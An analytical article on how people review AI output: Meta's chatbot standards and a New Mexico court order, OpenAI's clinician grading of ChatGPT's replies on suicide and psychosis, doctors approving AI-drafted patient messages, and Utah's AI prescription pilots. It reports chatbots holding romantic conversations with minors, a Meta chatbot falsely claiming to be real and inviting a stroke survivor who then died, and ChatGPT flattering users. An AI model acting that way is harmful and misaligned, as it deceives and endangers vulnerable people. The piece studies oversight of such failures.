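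In March a jury found that Meta had violated New Mexico's consumer protection law 75,000 times in what it told young users about the risks of its social media platforms. The jury set the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, a total of $375 million. In August the judge, Bryan Biedscheid, issued an order that covers chatbots. The First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026) requires Meta to "prohibit and prevent" romantic or sexualised interactions between its chatbots and New Mexico users under 18. Meta must also stop adults from using the chatbots to simulate or discuss such interactions with a minor.

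The order requires Meta both to write a better rule and to make sure that the chatbots follow it. The judge was unimpressed by Meta's surprise that young people did not use the chatbots as instructed, since the company had argued at length that they evade its age checks. But he let Meta decide how to make the chatbots comply. He ordered that a person review each user report of child sexual exploitation within 48 hours, but set no such requirement for chatbot replies. He also refused the state's request for an independent child safety monitor and told Meta to report on its progress twice a year for five years.

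Huamani and Schuettler (2026), in *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta*, report that the ruling, which cost Meta another $567 million, protects only children in New Mexico and sets no deadline for the new features. Meta said it would appeal.

On 26 August, Meta settled with 52 attorneys general over claims that its social media platforms were addictive and harmful to children. Colorado's attorney general said that day that chatbots "pose a comparable concern", Whitford and Miller reported in *AI chatbots offer next front for US state AGs following Meta settlement* (2026).

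### Why several approvals did not stop the examples

The best evidence is the reason given for the cancer example. Horwitz reported that the document described the claim as "obviously incorrect" but permitted it because no Meta policy required information to be accurate. Whoever wrote this was checking whether the reply broke a rule, and would hardly have accepted it if the test had been whether it was a good answer for a person with cancer.

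The same narrow question could explain why Meta approved the examples about children, although it is unclear what Meta asked each department to check. A lawyer might look for illegal content, a policy specialist for conflicts with existing rules, and an engineer for instructions that contractors could not apply. All three could then approve a reply even if none of them would want a child to receive it.

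Several approvals add protection only if the approvers judge separately and ask different questions. If four departments judge separately and each has a 50% chance of objecting to a bad example, all four will miss it about 6% of the time (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). If all four check only for broken rules, an example that breaks none will always pass. The document's length further weakens the protection, because a busy approver may assume a colleague has read the pages on children.

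The list of approvers that Reuters reported does not mention doctors or specialists in child development. Child safety staff may have taken part as members of the policy department, and some of them had doubts about related products. Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy, wrote in January 2024 that he did not consider romantic characters under 18 "advisable or defensible" in a product for adults, according to a Guardian report on the court filing relayed by The Western Journal. Antigone Davis, the global head of safety, wanted to stop adults from creating such characters.

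Sinha and Davis were writing about adults who use childlike characters, so their messages do not prove that they objected to the examples. But the messages suggest that Meta had the necessary expertise and gave it too little influence. According to LexisNexis' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors*, the state alleges that Meta, "driven by Zuckerberg", rejected its integrity staff's recommendations. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* cites an employee who wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls and met resistance from the leaders of the generative AI group. The same filing shows that Zuckerberg opposed "explicit" conversations with minors, so the dispute was partly about which conversations to prohibit.

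Commercial pressure probably made it harder to object. Two people told Horwitz that Zuckerberg scolded product managers in 2024 for introducing digital companions too cautiously and complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. A safety specialist who can only advise, like OpenAI's testers in April 2025, will struggle against a chief executive who wants a more engaging product.

Nobody outside Meta and its contractors appears to have reviewed the text before Reuters did. Meta removed the worst examples within two weeks of the reporters' questions, which suggests that an outside reader could have stopped them much earlier. The company had experience with outside advice on its rules for users' posts. Its public page on the *Child sexual exploitation, abuse and nudity* rules has a log of changes and mentions discussions with outside experts such as the Facebook Safety Advisory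 Board.

Even for posts, though, Meta has long given its moderators confidential guidelines beyond those it publishes, according to Platformer's *Inside Meta’s dehumanizing new speech policies for trans people*. The case for outside review is also stronger for chatbot rules than for rules about posts. In the Reuters article, Stanford law professor Evelyn Douek distinguished between a platform that lets a user post troubling content and one that produces the content itself.

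Approvers can also overlook what a document leaves out. Horwitz found no restriction in the standards on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive problems after a stroke, exchanged messages with a Meta chatbot called Big sis Billie. It assured him it was real and gave him an address in New York. He fell on his way to catch a train there in March 2025 and died three days later. An approver who checked every example would not have found this problem, because none of the examples covered it.

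Meta could have caught both kinds of fault by testing the draft standards on new conversations. For instance, contractors could have graded 200 such conversations, and child safety specialists could then have read every reply that passed. The specialists would have judged what the standards allow in practice, and could have objected to replies that no example covers.

### The case for written and published rules

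Written examples are still useful despite the scandal. Contractors told only to "be appropriate with minors" must guess what that means, and they may guess differently. Examples settle many of these cases and make it easier to check whether contractors apply the rules consistently. They can also show how to refuse without lecturing. When a user asked for a topless picture of the singer Taylor Swift, Meta's standards suggested responding with an image of her holding an enormous fish.

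Written examples also leave evidence. Because the permission was in a document, reporters could quote it, Hawley could ask who had approved it, and Meta could delete it. Without the document, the same permission might have existed only in thousands of separate grading decisions. On his blog, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) understood why Meta had kept the standards confidential but called such documents some of the best documentation of how these systems can be expected to behave.

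Deleting an example does not undo its effect on a model Meta has already trained. The company would need to find and correct the grades that relied on it and retrain the model, or block the behaviour with a separate filter.

OpenAI publishes its Model Spec, including sample conversations with good and bad replies, and anyone can compare its versions. In December 2025 the company added principles for users under 18 that rule out immersive romantic role play. If OpenAI had approved examples like Meta's in the Model Spec, parents and child psychologists could have objected as soon as it was published.

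Publishing the rules has limits too. Companies may word public rules more vaguely than the instructions they give contractors, and very detailed public examples could help users find ways around them. A model may also break its published rules, as ChatGPT did in April 2025 when it flattered users contrary to the Model Spec. But outsiders could at least identify the rule it had broken, whereas parents whose child received a romantic message from a Meta chatbot that summer could not have known that the company's standards permitted it.

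## Clinicians grading ChatGPT's replies about suicide and psychosis

OpenAI involved clinicians in 2025 when it tried to improve how ChatGPT replies to people in mental distress, whereas the approvers Reuters listed at Meta did not include doctors. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) reports the results for a version of GPT-5 released on 3 October. It covers three subjects: suicide and self-harm; psychosis (losing touch with reality) and mania (an abnormally excited state); and emotional reliance on the chatbot.

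These clinicians don't watch over live conversations. They help decide what a good reply is and grade samples of replies.

### From a definition to a trained model

In August 2025, OpenAI gave the example of a user who has not slept for two nights and enthusiastically announces that he can drive around the clock because he is invincible. ChatGPT might have missed the danger and encouraged the idea by exploring it with him. OpenAI's procedure for correcting such faults has five steps:

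1. Staff define the harm. They write a detailed guide, which OpenAI calls a taxonomy, to the warning signs and to good and bad replies. A good reply to the driver explains that going without sleep is dangerous and recommends rest.
2. They measure how often and where the problem arises, using test conversations, real ones and research with users.
3. Outside mental-health and safety experts review the definitions and policies.
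4. OpenAI trains the model further and changes the product. In 2025 it also added crisis hotlines and reminders to take breaks, and moved sensitive conversations from other models to safer ones.
5. Staff measure again and repeat the earlier steps where necessary.

The second measurement uses the same taxonomy as the training. If the taxonomy omits a warning sign, the model may never learn to recognise it, and the measurement will not reveal the gap. This makes the review in the third step particularly important.

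OpenAI drew the clinicians from a network of nearly 300 physicians and psychologists who have practised in 60 countries. More than 170 of them contributed over several months. Some wrote ideal replies, some rated the safety of replies from different models, and others analysed replies or gave general advice. OpenAI does not report how many did each task, so far fewer than 170 may have graded replies.

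### How many users show these signs

OpenAI also estimated how common the three problems are among ChatGPT's users.

| Sign | Share of users in a given week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% (explicit signs) | 0.05% (explicit or implicit signs, including suicidal thoughts) |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

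Some users appear in more than one row. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* that the first group includes roughly 1.2 million people a week. By the same calculation, about 560,000 people a week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT has since grown to more than 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the first group is still 0.15% of users, it now includes more than 1.35 million people a week.

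These estimates are sensitive to classifier errors because the signs are so rare. Suppose a classifier flags 0.15% of users. If it catches every real case but also wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else, the true share is about 0.10%. If it makes no false alarms but misses half the real cases, the true share is 0.30%. OpenAI did not publish the precision or recall behind its estimates. The estimates also do not show whether ChatGPT made anyone's condition better or worse.

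### What the clinicians found

Psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed more than 1,800 replies to serious situations and compared the new GPT-5 with earlier models. OpenAI also had software grade replies in live traffic and in a fixed test.

| Subject | Clinicians: fall in undesired replies since GPT-4o | Live traffic: estimated fall since the August GPT-5 | Automated test: replies that met OpenAI's standard, August and October GPT-5 |
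|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar | 39% (677 replies) | 65% | 27%, then 92% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 52% (630 replies) | 65% | 77%, then 91% |
| Emotional reliance | 42% (507 replies) | About 80% | 50%, then 97% |

The clinicians found that the new model gave 39% fewer poor replies than GPT-4o. The software found a larger fall, 65%, even though it compared the new model with a more recent one, the first GPT-5. In August, OpenAI had reported that the first GPT-5 gave over 25% fewer poor replies in mental-health emergencies than GPT-4o. A further fall of 65% would bring the total fall from GPT-4o to at least 74%, because 0.75 × 0.35 is about 0.26.

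These figures come from different conversations, so they don't contradict each other. But the clinicians may also have objected to things the taxonomy left out. Software that grades by the taxonomy cannot mark a reply down for those things, and the model had been trained to follow the same taxonomy.

The clinicians' percentages also don't show what share of replies were still bad. A 39% fall could mean a drop from 50% of replies to 30.5%, or from 10% to 6.1%. OpenAI doesn't say whether the clinicians knew which model had written each reply. A grader who knows a reply comes from the new, supposedly safer model may judge it more kindly.

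### What 71–77% agreement means for a pass mark

OpenAI's clinicians reached the same verdict on a reply 71–77% of the time. If two clinicians each graded the same 100 replies, they would disagree on about 23 to 29 of them.

| | B: desirable | B: undesirable | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: desirable | 62 | 13 | 75 |
| A: undesirable | 13 | 12 | 25 |
| Total | 75 | 25 | 100 |

The two graders agree on 74 of the 100 replies, but two people who each approved 75 at random would agree on about 62.5 (0.75 × 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.625). Statisticians measure how much of the possible improvement over chance the graders achieve, which is (74 − 62.5) / (100 − 62.5), or about 0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. OpenAI published only the raw percentages and called the agreement "fair".

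Suppose the company will release the model only if 80% of its replies are desirable. The model would fail on either clinician's ratings alone, with 75%. It would pass with 88% if a reply needed approval from at least one clinician, but fail with 62% if it needed approval from both. Because the two rules give scores 26 points apart, a pass mark means little unless the company also states how it settles disagreements.

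At least one of the two clinicians objected to 38 replies, but both objected to only 12 of them. They disagreed on the other 26. When clinicians disagree about a reply on suicide, a company could send it to a third clinician instead of accepting the more lenient grade.

Disagreement among clinicians matters less when comparing models. A strict clinician who grades both the old and the new model will mark both down, so much of the difference between them will remain. The 39–52% falls are therefore more reliable than a claim that the new model met some absolute standard of safety.

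### Why clinicians disagree

*Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026) studied the causes of such disagreement. Three psychiatrists graded 360 replies from four models to invented messages about mental health. They practised together for 90 minutes, then graded alone, without knowing which model had written each reply. They graded eight qualities, such as empathy and the likelihood of harm, on five-point scales.

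Only about 27% of the variation in the psychiatrists' grades came from differences between the replies. The rest came from differences between the psychiatrists and from measurement error. They disagreed most about replies on hallucinations and suicide, and least about replies on attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder.

In interviews, the psychiatrists gave coherent reasons for their grades. The first mainly considered whether a reply could hurt someone. The second worried that a safe but cold reply would make a person close the chat and not try again. The third thought a chatbot that knows nothing of the user's circumstances should say explicitly that it is an AI and not a professional. Few replies did, so this psychiatrist gave 92% of all replies a 2 out of 5 for respecting boundaries. When the first psychiatrist gave a 4 for boundaries, the third nearly always gave a 2, so averaging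 their grades produces a 3 that neither thought was right.

The 27% figure makes the disagreement look somewhat worse than it was. If most replies are of similar quality, graders have few differences to detect, and small differences in strictness account for most of the variation. A typical grade was only about half a point from the three psychiatrists' average. Three people also cannot represent a profession. But longer practice sessions would probably not have settled the argument about boundaries, because the psychiatrists understood the scale and disagreed about what a chatbot should do.

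Clinicians seem to agree more when the questions are more specific. Bentley and colleagues work for Spring Health, a mental-health company, and studied its scoring guide, VERA-MH. The guide contains questions about particular behaviour, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts or named a suitable crisis service. Six of the company's clinicians graded 90 simulated conversations, with three assigned to each. Any two of them agreed on about 83% of the ratings, and the agreement score after correcting for chance was 0.77.

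Clinicians can agree more easily on whether a chatbot asked a question than on how empathetic it was. These clinicians also shared an employer and had trained on the same guide, so others might agree less. Even so, in 27.5% of the disagreements, one clinician rated as best practice what another considered potentially very harmful.

An AI judge can apply such a guide to far more conversations than clinicians can. Bentley and colleagues tested four AI judges, which matched the clinicians' majority verdict about as well as the clinicians matched one another. But the judges identified only 77–85% of the ratings where the majority saw a high potential for harm, so a company that relied on one of them alone could miss about one in five of the worst failures.

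*A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) reports a similar comparison with 27 clinicians. Their ratings of concerning replies correlated at 0.41 with one another and at 0.49 with an AI judge's. A judge can match a typical clinician more closely than a colleague does without being a better clinician, because each person's ratings combine a view the group shares with individual habits, and the judge may have fewer such habits. If the judge had captured the shared view perfectly, its correlation with the clinicians would have been about 0.64, the square root of 0.41.

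### How hard test cases affect the percentages

OpenAI built these tests around cases in which its existing models gave poor replies, according to its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025). The rise from 27% to 92% therefore does not show that ChatGPT used to fail most people with psychosis, or that it now fails one in twelve.

This choice lowers the old model's score and can exaggerate the improvement. Two equally good models might each fail on 10 of 100 conversations, with no overlap. A test built from the first model's 10 failures would then score the first model at 0% and the second at 100%. OpenAI's new model probably did improve, since the clinicians' grades and the live measurements also indicate improvement, but the test cannot show by how much.

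OpenAI still has good reason to use hard cases, because a random sample would contain too few failures to compare two versions. In an account of GPT-5.1, it describes its tests as close to a "worst case". They are usually very long conversations in which older models have already given bad replies, so the new model has to recover from a poor start.

After deployment, even a low failure rate can affect many people. If 1% of the estimated 1.2 million users who show signs of suicidal planning each week received a harmful reply, that would be 12,000 people.

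Later scores rose and then fell. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that four successive models scored 83.6%, 93.6%, 88.4% and 87.8% on hard self-harm conversations. The last two scores, for GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant, are not significantly different.

By then OpenAI had also introduced simulated users that respond to whatever the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong gradually, which isn't possible with a fixed script. GPT-5.5 Instant did about as well as its predecessor in these simulations. A trial with real users showed no increase in bad replies about self-harm, mental health or emotional reliance, and OpenAI promised to investigate the differences between its offline and online results.

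### How experts revise their criteria

OpenAI does not describe how its clinicians' standards changed as they worked. Szymanski, Anuyah and colleagues (2026) observed how experts' standards changed in a less dangerous field, and reported it in *Key Considerations for Domain Expert Involvement in LLM Design and Evaluation*. For 12 weeks in 2025, one of them joined a team at an American university that was building a chatbot to advise lecturers on teaching.

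The three developers first used online advice about good practice to draft grading criteria for an AI judge. They found these criteria too general and held three 90-minute workshops, each with two paid teaching experts. The experts edited the draft, looked at the chatbot's replies alongside the judge's scores, and finally tried the chatbot themselves.

Several experts struggled at first to remember that they were assessing the criteria, not the chatbot. The scores made the task more concrete. When the experts disagreed with a score, they tried to clarify the wording, adjusted the numerical scale or added context. For instance, if the criterion was whether a reply "gives practical advice", a judge might give full marks to a list of generic tips. An expert who saw that score could change the criterion to whether the advice suits the class the lecturer described.

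The changes were small, partly because the team could not rerun the judge during the workshop, so the experts could not check whether their new wording produced a better score. One expert asked for this kind of live editing. Trying the chatbot afterwards revealed usability problems but led to no major changes in the criteria.

The team then asked experts to grade whole conversations, but the work was too tedious, so the developers took it over. They believed the workshops had taught them how the experts would apply the criteria. They also adjusted the judge's instructions until its rankings came closer to the human ones. This saved time, but the people checking the judge were now mostly developers who had earlier found they lacked the expertise to write the criteria.

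If nearly every reply scored perfectly on a criterion, the developers considered it less important and tried another. This makes sense for comparing two models, but it would be risky for replies about suicide. A company should keep checking that the chatbot offers crisis contacts even if the last five versions did.

The study covers a single team, and its experts were not judging life-or-death matters. Still, clinicians who grade hundreds of replies may well change their standards as they go. A company could check by having them regrade some of the first replies at the end, without seeing their earlier grades. If the two sets of grades differ noticeably, part of an apparent improvement between models may come from a change in the graders' standards.

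### Carrying context from one conversation to the next

Most of this grading concerns single replies or single conversations, but a person's distress may become clear only over several conversations. For example, a user might describe a suicide plan on Monday and open a new chat on Thursday to ask for help with a letter to her family. The second request looks harmless on its own. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that safeguards could also weaken within a single chat as it grew longer. ChatGPT might offer a hotline when the user first mentioned suicide, then give a reply that violated its safeguards many messages later.

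OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes a partial remedy called safety summaries. A model trained to write them makes short factual notes about earlier warning signs, which the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious concern. Psychiatrists and psychologists from OpenAI's network advised on when to create a note, how much of the past it should cover and how long ChatGPT should take it into account.

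In tests across several conversations, safe replies from GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, rose by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, they rose by 50% and 16%, respectively. OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. If the 39% is a relative gain, safe replies could have risen from 50% to about 70%, which would leave many unsafe replies, or from 70% to about 97%.

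OpenAI also checked the notes. Across more than 4,000 evaluations, they averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy. Because OpenAI published only the averages, we can't tell how serious the inaccuracies were. Most notes could have had a minor flaw, with about two thirds scoring 4 and the rest 5, or one in six could have been badly wrong, with about 83% scoring 5 and 17% scoring 1.

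A badly wrong note could do harm. If it records a novelist's research as a personal plan, ChatGPT's replies may be overly cautious when she later asks about something harmless, and she may not understand why. ChatGPT may also miss the next warning sign if a note records a real plan as fiction. In ordinary chats, users showed no meaningful preference between replies with and without the notes, but few of those users would have had a note, so the result is weak evidence about people affected by a wrong one.

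In September 2026, OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on conversations in which the danger usually isn't clear from any single message, then repeated the test with safety context from other chats. The new model improved on every set.

### Tests by outsiders

Transluce, an independent AI research group, published a much larger test in August 2026. The group simulated more than 50,000 conversations between people in crisis and 77 versions of chatbots from several companies. OpenAI and Anthropic provided anonymised information about how real users seek mental-health support, which made the simulations more realistic.

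Newer models replied much better to people in obvious crisis, which supports OpenAI's account that its models improved. They still sometimes struggled with less clear cases, such as creative writing and role play about suicide. A request for a character's farewell letter may come from a novelist or from someone planning to die, and it may be impossible to tell which from the text alone. A safety summary might help if the user has written about suicide before, but not if the request is the first sign of risk.

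Nix (2026), in *AI Chatbots Often Fail To Help Users in Mental-Health Crisis*, reported on new research that found chatbots were good at spotting distress but frequently failed to refer users to help.

Bentley and colleagues had found similar gaps in their simulated conversations with GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Gemini 3. According to their main AI judge, in half of the 90 conversations the chatbot failed to establish whether the user was having suicidal thoughts or was currently unsafe. In 23%, it failed to provide mental-health resources, to encourage the user to turn to someone they trusted, or both. In 12%, it failed to name a valid 24-hour crisis service.

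## Doctors approving AI-written messages and prescriptions

The clinicians who worked with OpenAI graded samples of replies, and ChatGPT's users received the rest without anyone reading them first. In many US hospital systems, a language model drafts the answer to a patient's message, and a clinician reads and edits it before sending it. In Utah, doctors also approve prescriptions that AI systems have prepared. Both arrangements rely on a busy doctor noticing mistakes in text that looks finished. Utah lets the companies drop the approval in stages if the first few hundred patients come to no harm.

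### From the patient's message to the reply

Most US health systems let patients write to their doctors through an online portal. These portals have become a heavy burden on doctors. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* cites research in which primary care doctors typically spent an hour and a half a day on about 150 inbox messages, or about 36 seconds per message.

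In April 2023, Epic Systems, a large maker of medical record software, announced a pilot of AI-drafted replies. Many health systems have since introduced the tool widely, according to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence to Improve Kidney Care*. When a message arrives, the software sends it to a language model along with standing instructions and parts of the patient's record, such as current medicines and recent test results. The clinician sees a draft next to the message and can edit the draft or start with a blank page. The patient receives nothing until the clinician presses send.

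Some errors aren't apparent from the draft alone. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a test of OpenAI's GPT-4 on portal messages from the accounts of patients aged 12 to 17, whose parents also use those accounts. When someone other than the patient had written the message, GPT-4 recognised this only 76% of the time. It revealed confidential information that nobody had asked for in fewer than 1% of cases. But a medically correct answer about contraception can do harm if a parent reads it, and a doctor who checks only whether the answer is medically correct will approve it.

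### How much time the drafts save

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025. Reviewers often rated the drafts as comparable to or better than clinicians' own replies, and several studies found them more empathetic. But in real clinics, doctors used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the tool had lightened their work.

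Individual hospitals report similar results. In an early trial at Stanford, Garcia, Ma, Shah and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians used 20% of the drafts on average. They took as long as before to reply but reported less mental strain and exhaustion. At the University of California San Diego, Tai-Seale, Baxter, Vaida and colleagues (2024) found that doctors with the tool spent about 22% more time reading messages and sent replies that were about 18% longer. The time they spent replying did not change either. Mandal and colleagues (2025) later examined more than 55,000 drafts at NYU Langone Health in New York and found that clinicians used about 19% of them.

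A tool can write acceptable replies and still save no time, because doctors also spend time reading the drafts they reject. Suppose a doctor needs 60 seconds to write a reply, 20 seconds to read a draft and another 10 to correct a good one. Each draft she uses saves 30 seconds, and each one she rejects adds 20 seconds. If she uses one in five, she loses an average of 10 seconds per message (0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10). She breaks even if she uses two in five.

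She could also save time by reading the drafts less carefully. If she spends five seconds on each instead of 20, the drafts save her time overall even at the low rate of use, and a hospital that measures only time will record this as an improvement.

### What happens if nobody edits the draft

In *The effect of using a large language model to respond to patient messages* (2024), Chen, Guevara, Moningi and colleagues had GPT-4 answer invented questions from cancer patients and asked six radiation oncologists to assess the drafts. The doctors considered 58% of the drafts acceptable without changes. In 7.1% of their 156 assessments, they judged that the draft could cause severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) that it could cause death. The danger usually came from the advice about how urgently the patient needed care.

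Newer models would probably do better, and most portal messages are less serious than questions from people in cancer treatment. The study also found that replies doctors wrote with the help of a draft were closer in content to the draft than to replies doctors wrote alone. A draft can therefore influence what a doctor tells the patient even when she edits it, and this subtler effect may persist as models improve.

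### The simulation with planted errors

In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), Biro, Handley, McCurry and colleagues tested how well doctors catch such errors. Twenty practising primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages in a simulated inbox. The messages came with AI drafts, four of which contained errors planted by the researchers. The doctors could send a draft as it was, edit it or write their own answer.

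| For each of the four faulty drafts | Doctors out of 20 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the error | 13 to 15 | 65–75% |
| Sent the draft entirely unedited | 7 to 9 | 35–45% |

For each faulty draft, 13 to 15 doctors missed the error, and at most nine of them sent the draft unedited. At least four doctors per draft therefore changed something else, perhaps adding a greeting or softening a sentence, and left the error in. Hospitals often measure how much clinicians edit AI drafts, but this result suggests that edits are poor evidence that a doctor has checked the facts.

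The doctors mostly said they trusted the tool, and their behaviour fits the pattern of automation bias. One possible reason besides laziness is that 14 of the 18 drafts contained no planted error. A doctor who checked each draft against the record would usually have found nothing wrong, and people tend to check less when they rarely find mistakes. Drafts also remove some protection, because a doctor who writes her own answer about a dose has to look the dose up or remember it, while a doctor reading a draft only has to decide whether to doubt a plausible number.

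Omissions are particularly easy to miss because every sentence in a draft may be correct. If a patient on blood thinners mentions a fall and the draft gives sound advice about bruises, the doctor has to notice that it leaves out the question of whether the patient hit their head.

The simulation included only twenty doctors, and they didn't know the patients, whereas a family doctor might remember that a patient is allergic to penicillin. They also knew that no real person would come to harm. On the other hand, more than one draft in five contained a planted error, which is probably far above the rate in a working clinic, and doctors may well be less alert when errors are rarer. The study also doesn't show how many mistakes the same doctors would have made without drafts, so it can't establish whether the tool makes care more dangerous overall.

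Hospitals that get doctors to use more AI drafts may also send patients more dangerous errors. Suppose 20 of every 1,000 drafts contain a dangerous error and doctors miss 70% of those in the drafts they use. If they use 200 drafts picked without regard to quality, about three dangerous replies reach patients, compared with about eleven if they use 800. Some of the safety of today's tools may come from doctors rejecting most of the drafts.

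### Remedies that researchers have tested

Training doctors to use AI doesn't seem to be enough to protect them from its errors. For *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of instruction in using AI, including how to judge its output critically. Each doctor worked on six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For one group, three of the six recommendations contained deliberate errors. That group scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the group that received correct recommendations. The study had no untrained group, so training may have reduced the effect of the errors, but it clearly did not prevent it.

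Another approach is to change the order of the work. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, asked 199 people online to make meals more nutritious with help from an AI system that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to make their own choice before they saw the AI's, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These participants followed wrong advice less often than people who received the advice at once with an explanation, but they also liked the software less. The experiment involved meals, not patients, but a hospital could adapt it by having doctors note the main point of their answer before the AI's draft appears. This would lose much of the time saved, which is perhaps why the usual inbox tool shows the draft immediately.

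Careful review can work well in related tasks, such as checking medical notes that software transcribes from a doctor's speech. *For the record* cites a study in which human review reduced clinically significant errors in such notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. That task is easier in one respect, because a doctor who dictated a note knows what it should contain. In simulations of newer AI tools that write notes from a recorded visit, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note. A doctor with a full inbox has about an eighth of that time, 36 seconds, for each message.

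A hospital could also test how well its own doctors catch errors by planting some in a small number of drafts. It could have the software stop those drafts before they reached patients, and tell the doctor at once what she had missed. The hospital could then estimate how many real errors get through, and doctors who checked drafts would find errors more often. Doctors might resent the tests, and the software would have to stop every planted error from reaching a patient.

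### How the law treats a doctor's approval

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025, requires hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices to tell patients when generative AI has written a message about their clinical information. The message must also explain how to reach a human. Neither requirement applies if a licensed or certified provider has read and reviewed the message.

This exemption seems reasonable if the doctor has really checked the text, because she is then responsible for it much as if she had written it. But the law sets no minimum time or standard for the review. A doctor can glance at a faulty draft, send it unedited, and still satisfy her employer that she reviewed it, while the patient gets no warning that might have made him question it. The exemption also gives hospitals a reason to describe quick approval as review. A short notice on every AI-drafted message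 would avoid this, although patients might then trust carefully checked messages less than they should.

The EU AI Act explicitly addresses automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Article 14 applies to high-risk AI systems, a legal category that includes some medical software. Developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, stop them, and remain aware of automation bias. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

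Article 14 doesn't yet apply. Its duties were due to begin in August 2026 for many high-risk systems, but the EU's Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them. They now begin on 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in the National Law Review (2026). The later date is for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices. A tool that only drafts messages may not count as high-risk. Even where Article 14 applies, awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, as the trained doctors in Pakistan showed.

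Fear of lawsuits can push doctors to agree with an AI system even when they doubt it, because people may judge them more harshly for missing a problem the system flagged. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) summarises an experiment in which 652 adults read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed. When no AI was involved, 56.3% sided with the patient who was suing. When an AI system had flagged the bleed and the radiologist had still missed it, 72.9% did. That share fell to 48.8% when readers learned that half of the system's flags were false alarms.

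In a second study, about 75% of participants sided against a radiologist who had read the scan only after seeing the AI's flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had also read it beforehand. Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's output may therefore protect doctors in court as well as reducing automation bias.

### Two Utah pilots that remove approval in stages

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, created in 2024, can temporarily waive state rules for a company that wants to test an AI product, in return for safeguards and regular reports. State and federal laws don't technically allow AI programs to handle prescriptions, as Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) notes, but Utah waived those requirements and the US Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it does not plan to intervene.

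Doctronic, a company that runs a health chatbot, was the first to receive a waiver for prescriptions. Its AI system renews medicines that a doctor has already prescribed. Nolla Health followed in October 2026 with an AI system that issues new acne prescriptions from a short list of skin treatments. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) describes Nolla's three stages of review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), which the parties signed in October 2025, describes the stages for Doctronic.

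| | Nolla Health | Doctronic |
|---|---|---|
| What the AI does | Issues new acne prescriptions | Renews existing prescriptions for 30, 60 or 90 days |
| A doctor approves every prescription in advance | First 100 patients | First 250 patients |
| A doctor reviews every decision afterwards | Up to the 500th patient | Next 1,000 patients |
| A doctor reviews a sample | Weekly | Monthly, 5–10% of renewals |

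A new prescription requires a diagnosis, whereas a renewal continues a treatment a clinician has already chosen. Yet Nolla needs fewer than half as many approved patients as Doctronic before the first stage ends. The difference makes some sense because the medicines carry different risks. Acne creams can irritate the skin, and some are unsafe in pregnancy, but Doctronic's list includes blood thinners, drugs for irregular heartbeat and antidepressants.

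Doctronic patients first prove their identity and photograph the label or bottle of their medicine. The software compares this with a national prescription database and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. The chatbot then asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, symptoms, recent illnesses and any laboratory tests the patient should have had. If the answers fit the guidelines, the system approves the renewal; otherwise, it sends the case to a doctor. Patients and pharmacists can also ask for a doctor, and pharmacists can see from the renewal's label that it came from an AI system. The system may not prescribe controlled drugs or change a dose.

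The case for this is that patients are also harmed when they can't renew a medicine. Doctronic points out in its proposal that all but five of Utah's counties have a shortage of primary care doctors in at least some areas, and that clinicians often renew prescriptions without speaking to the patient. A chatbot that asks eight sets of questions may be more thorough. But three months into the pilot, the state did not yet have solid evidence of benefits, according to its own status page, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*.

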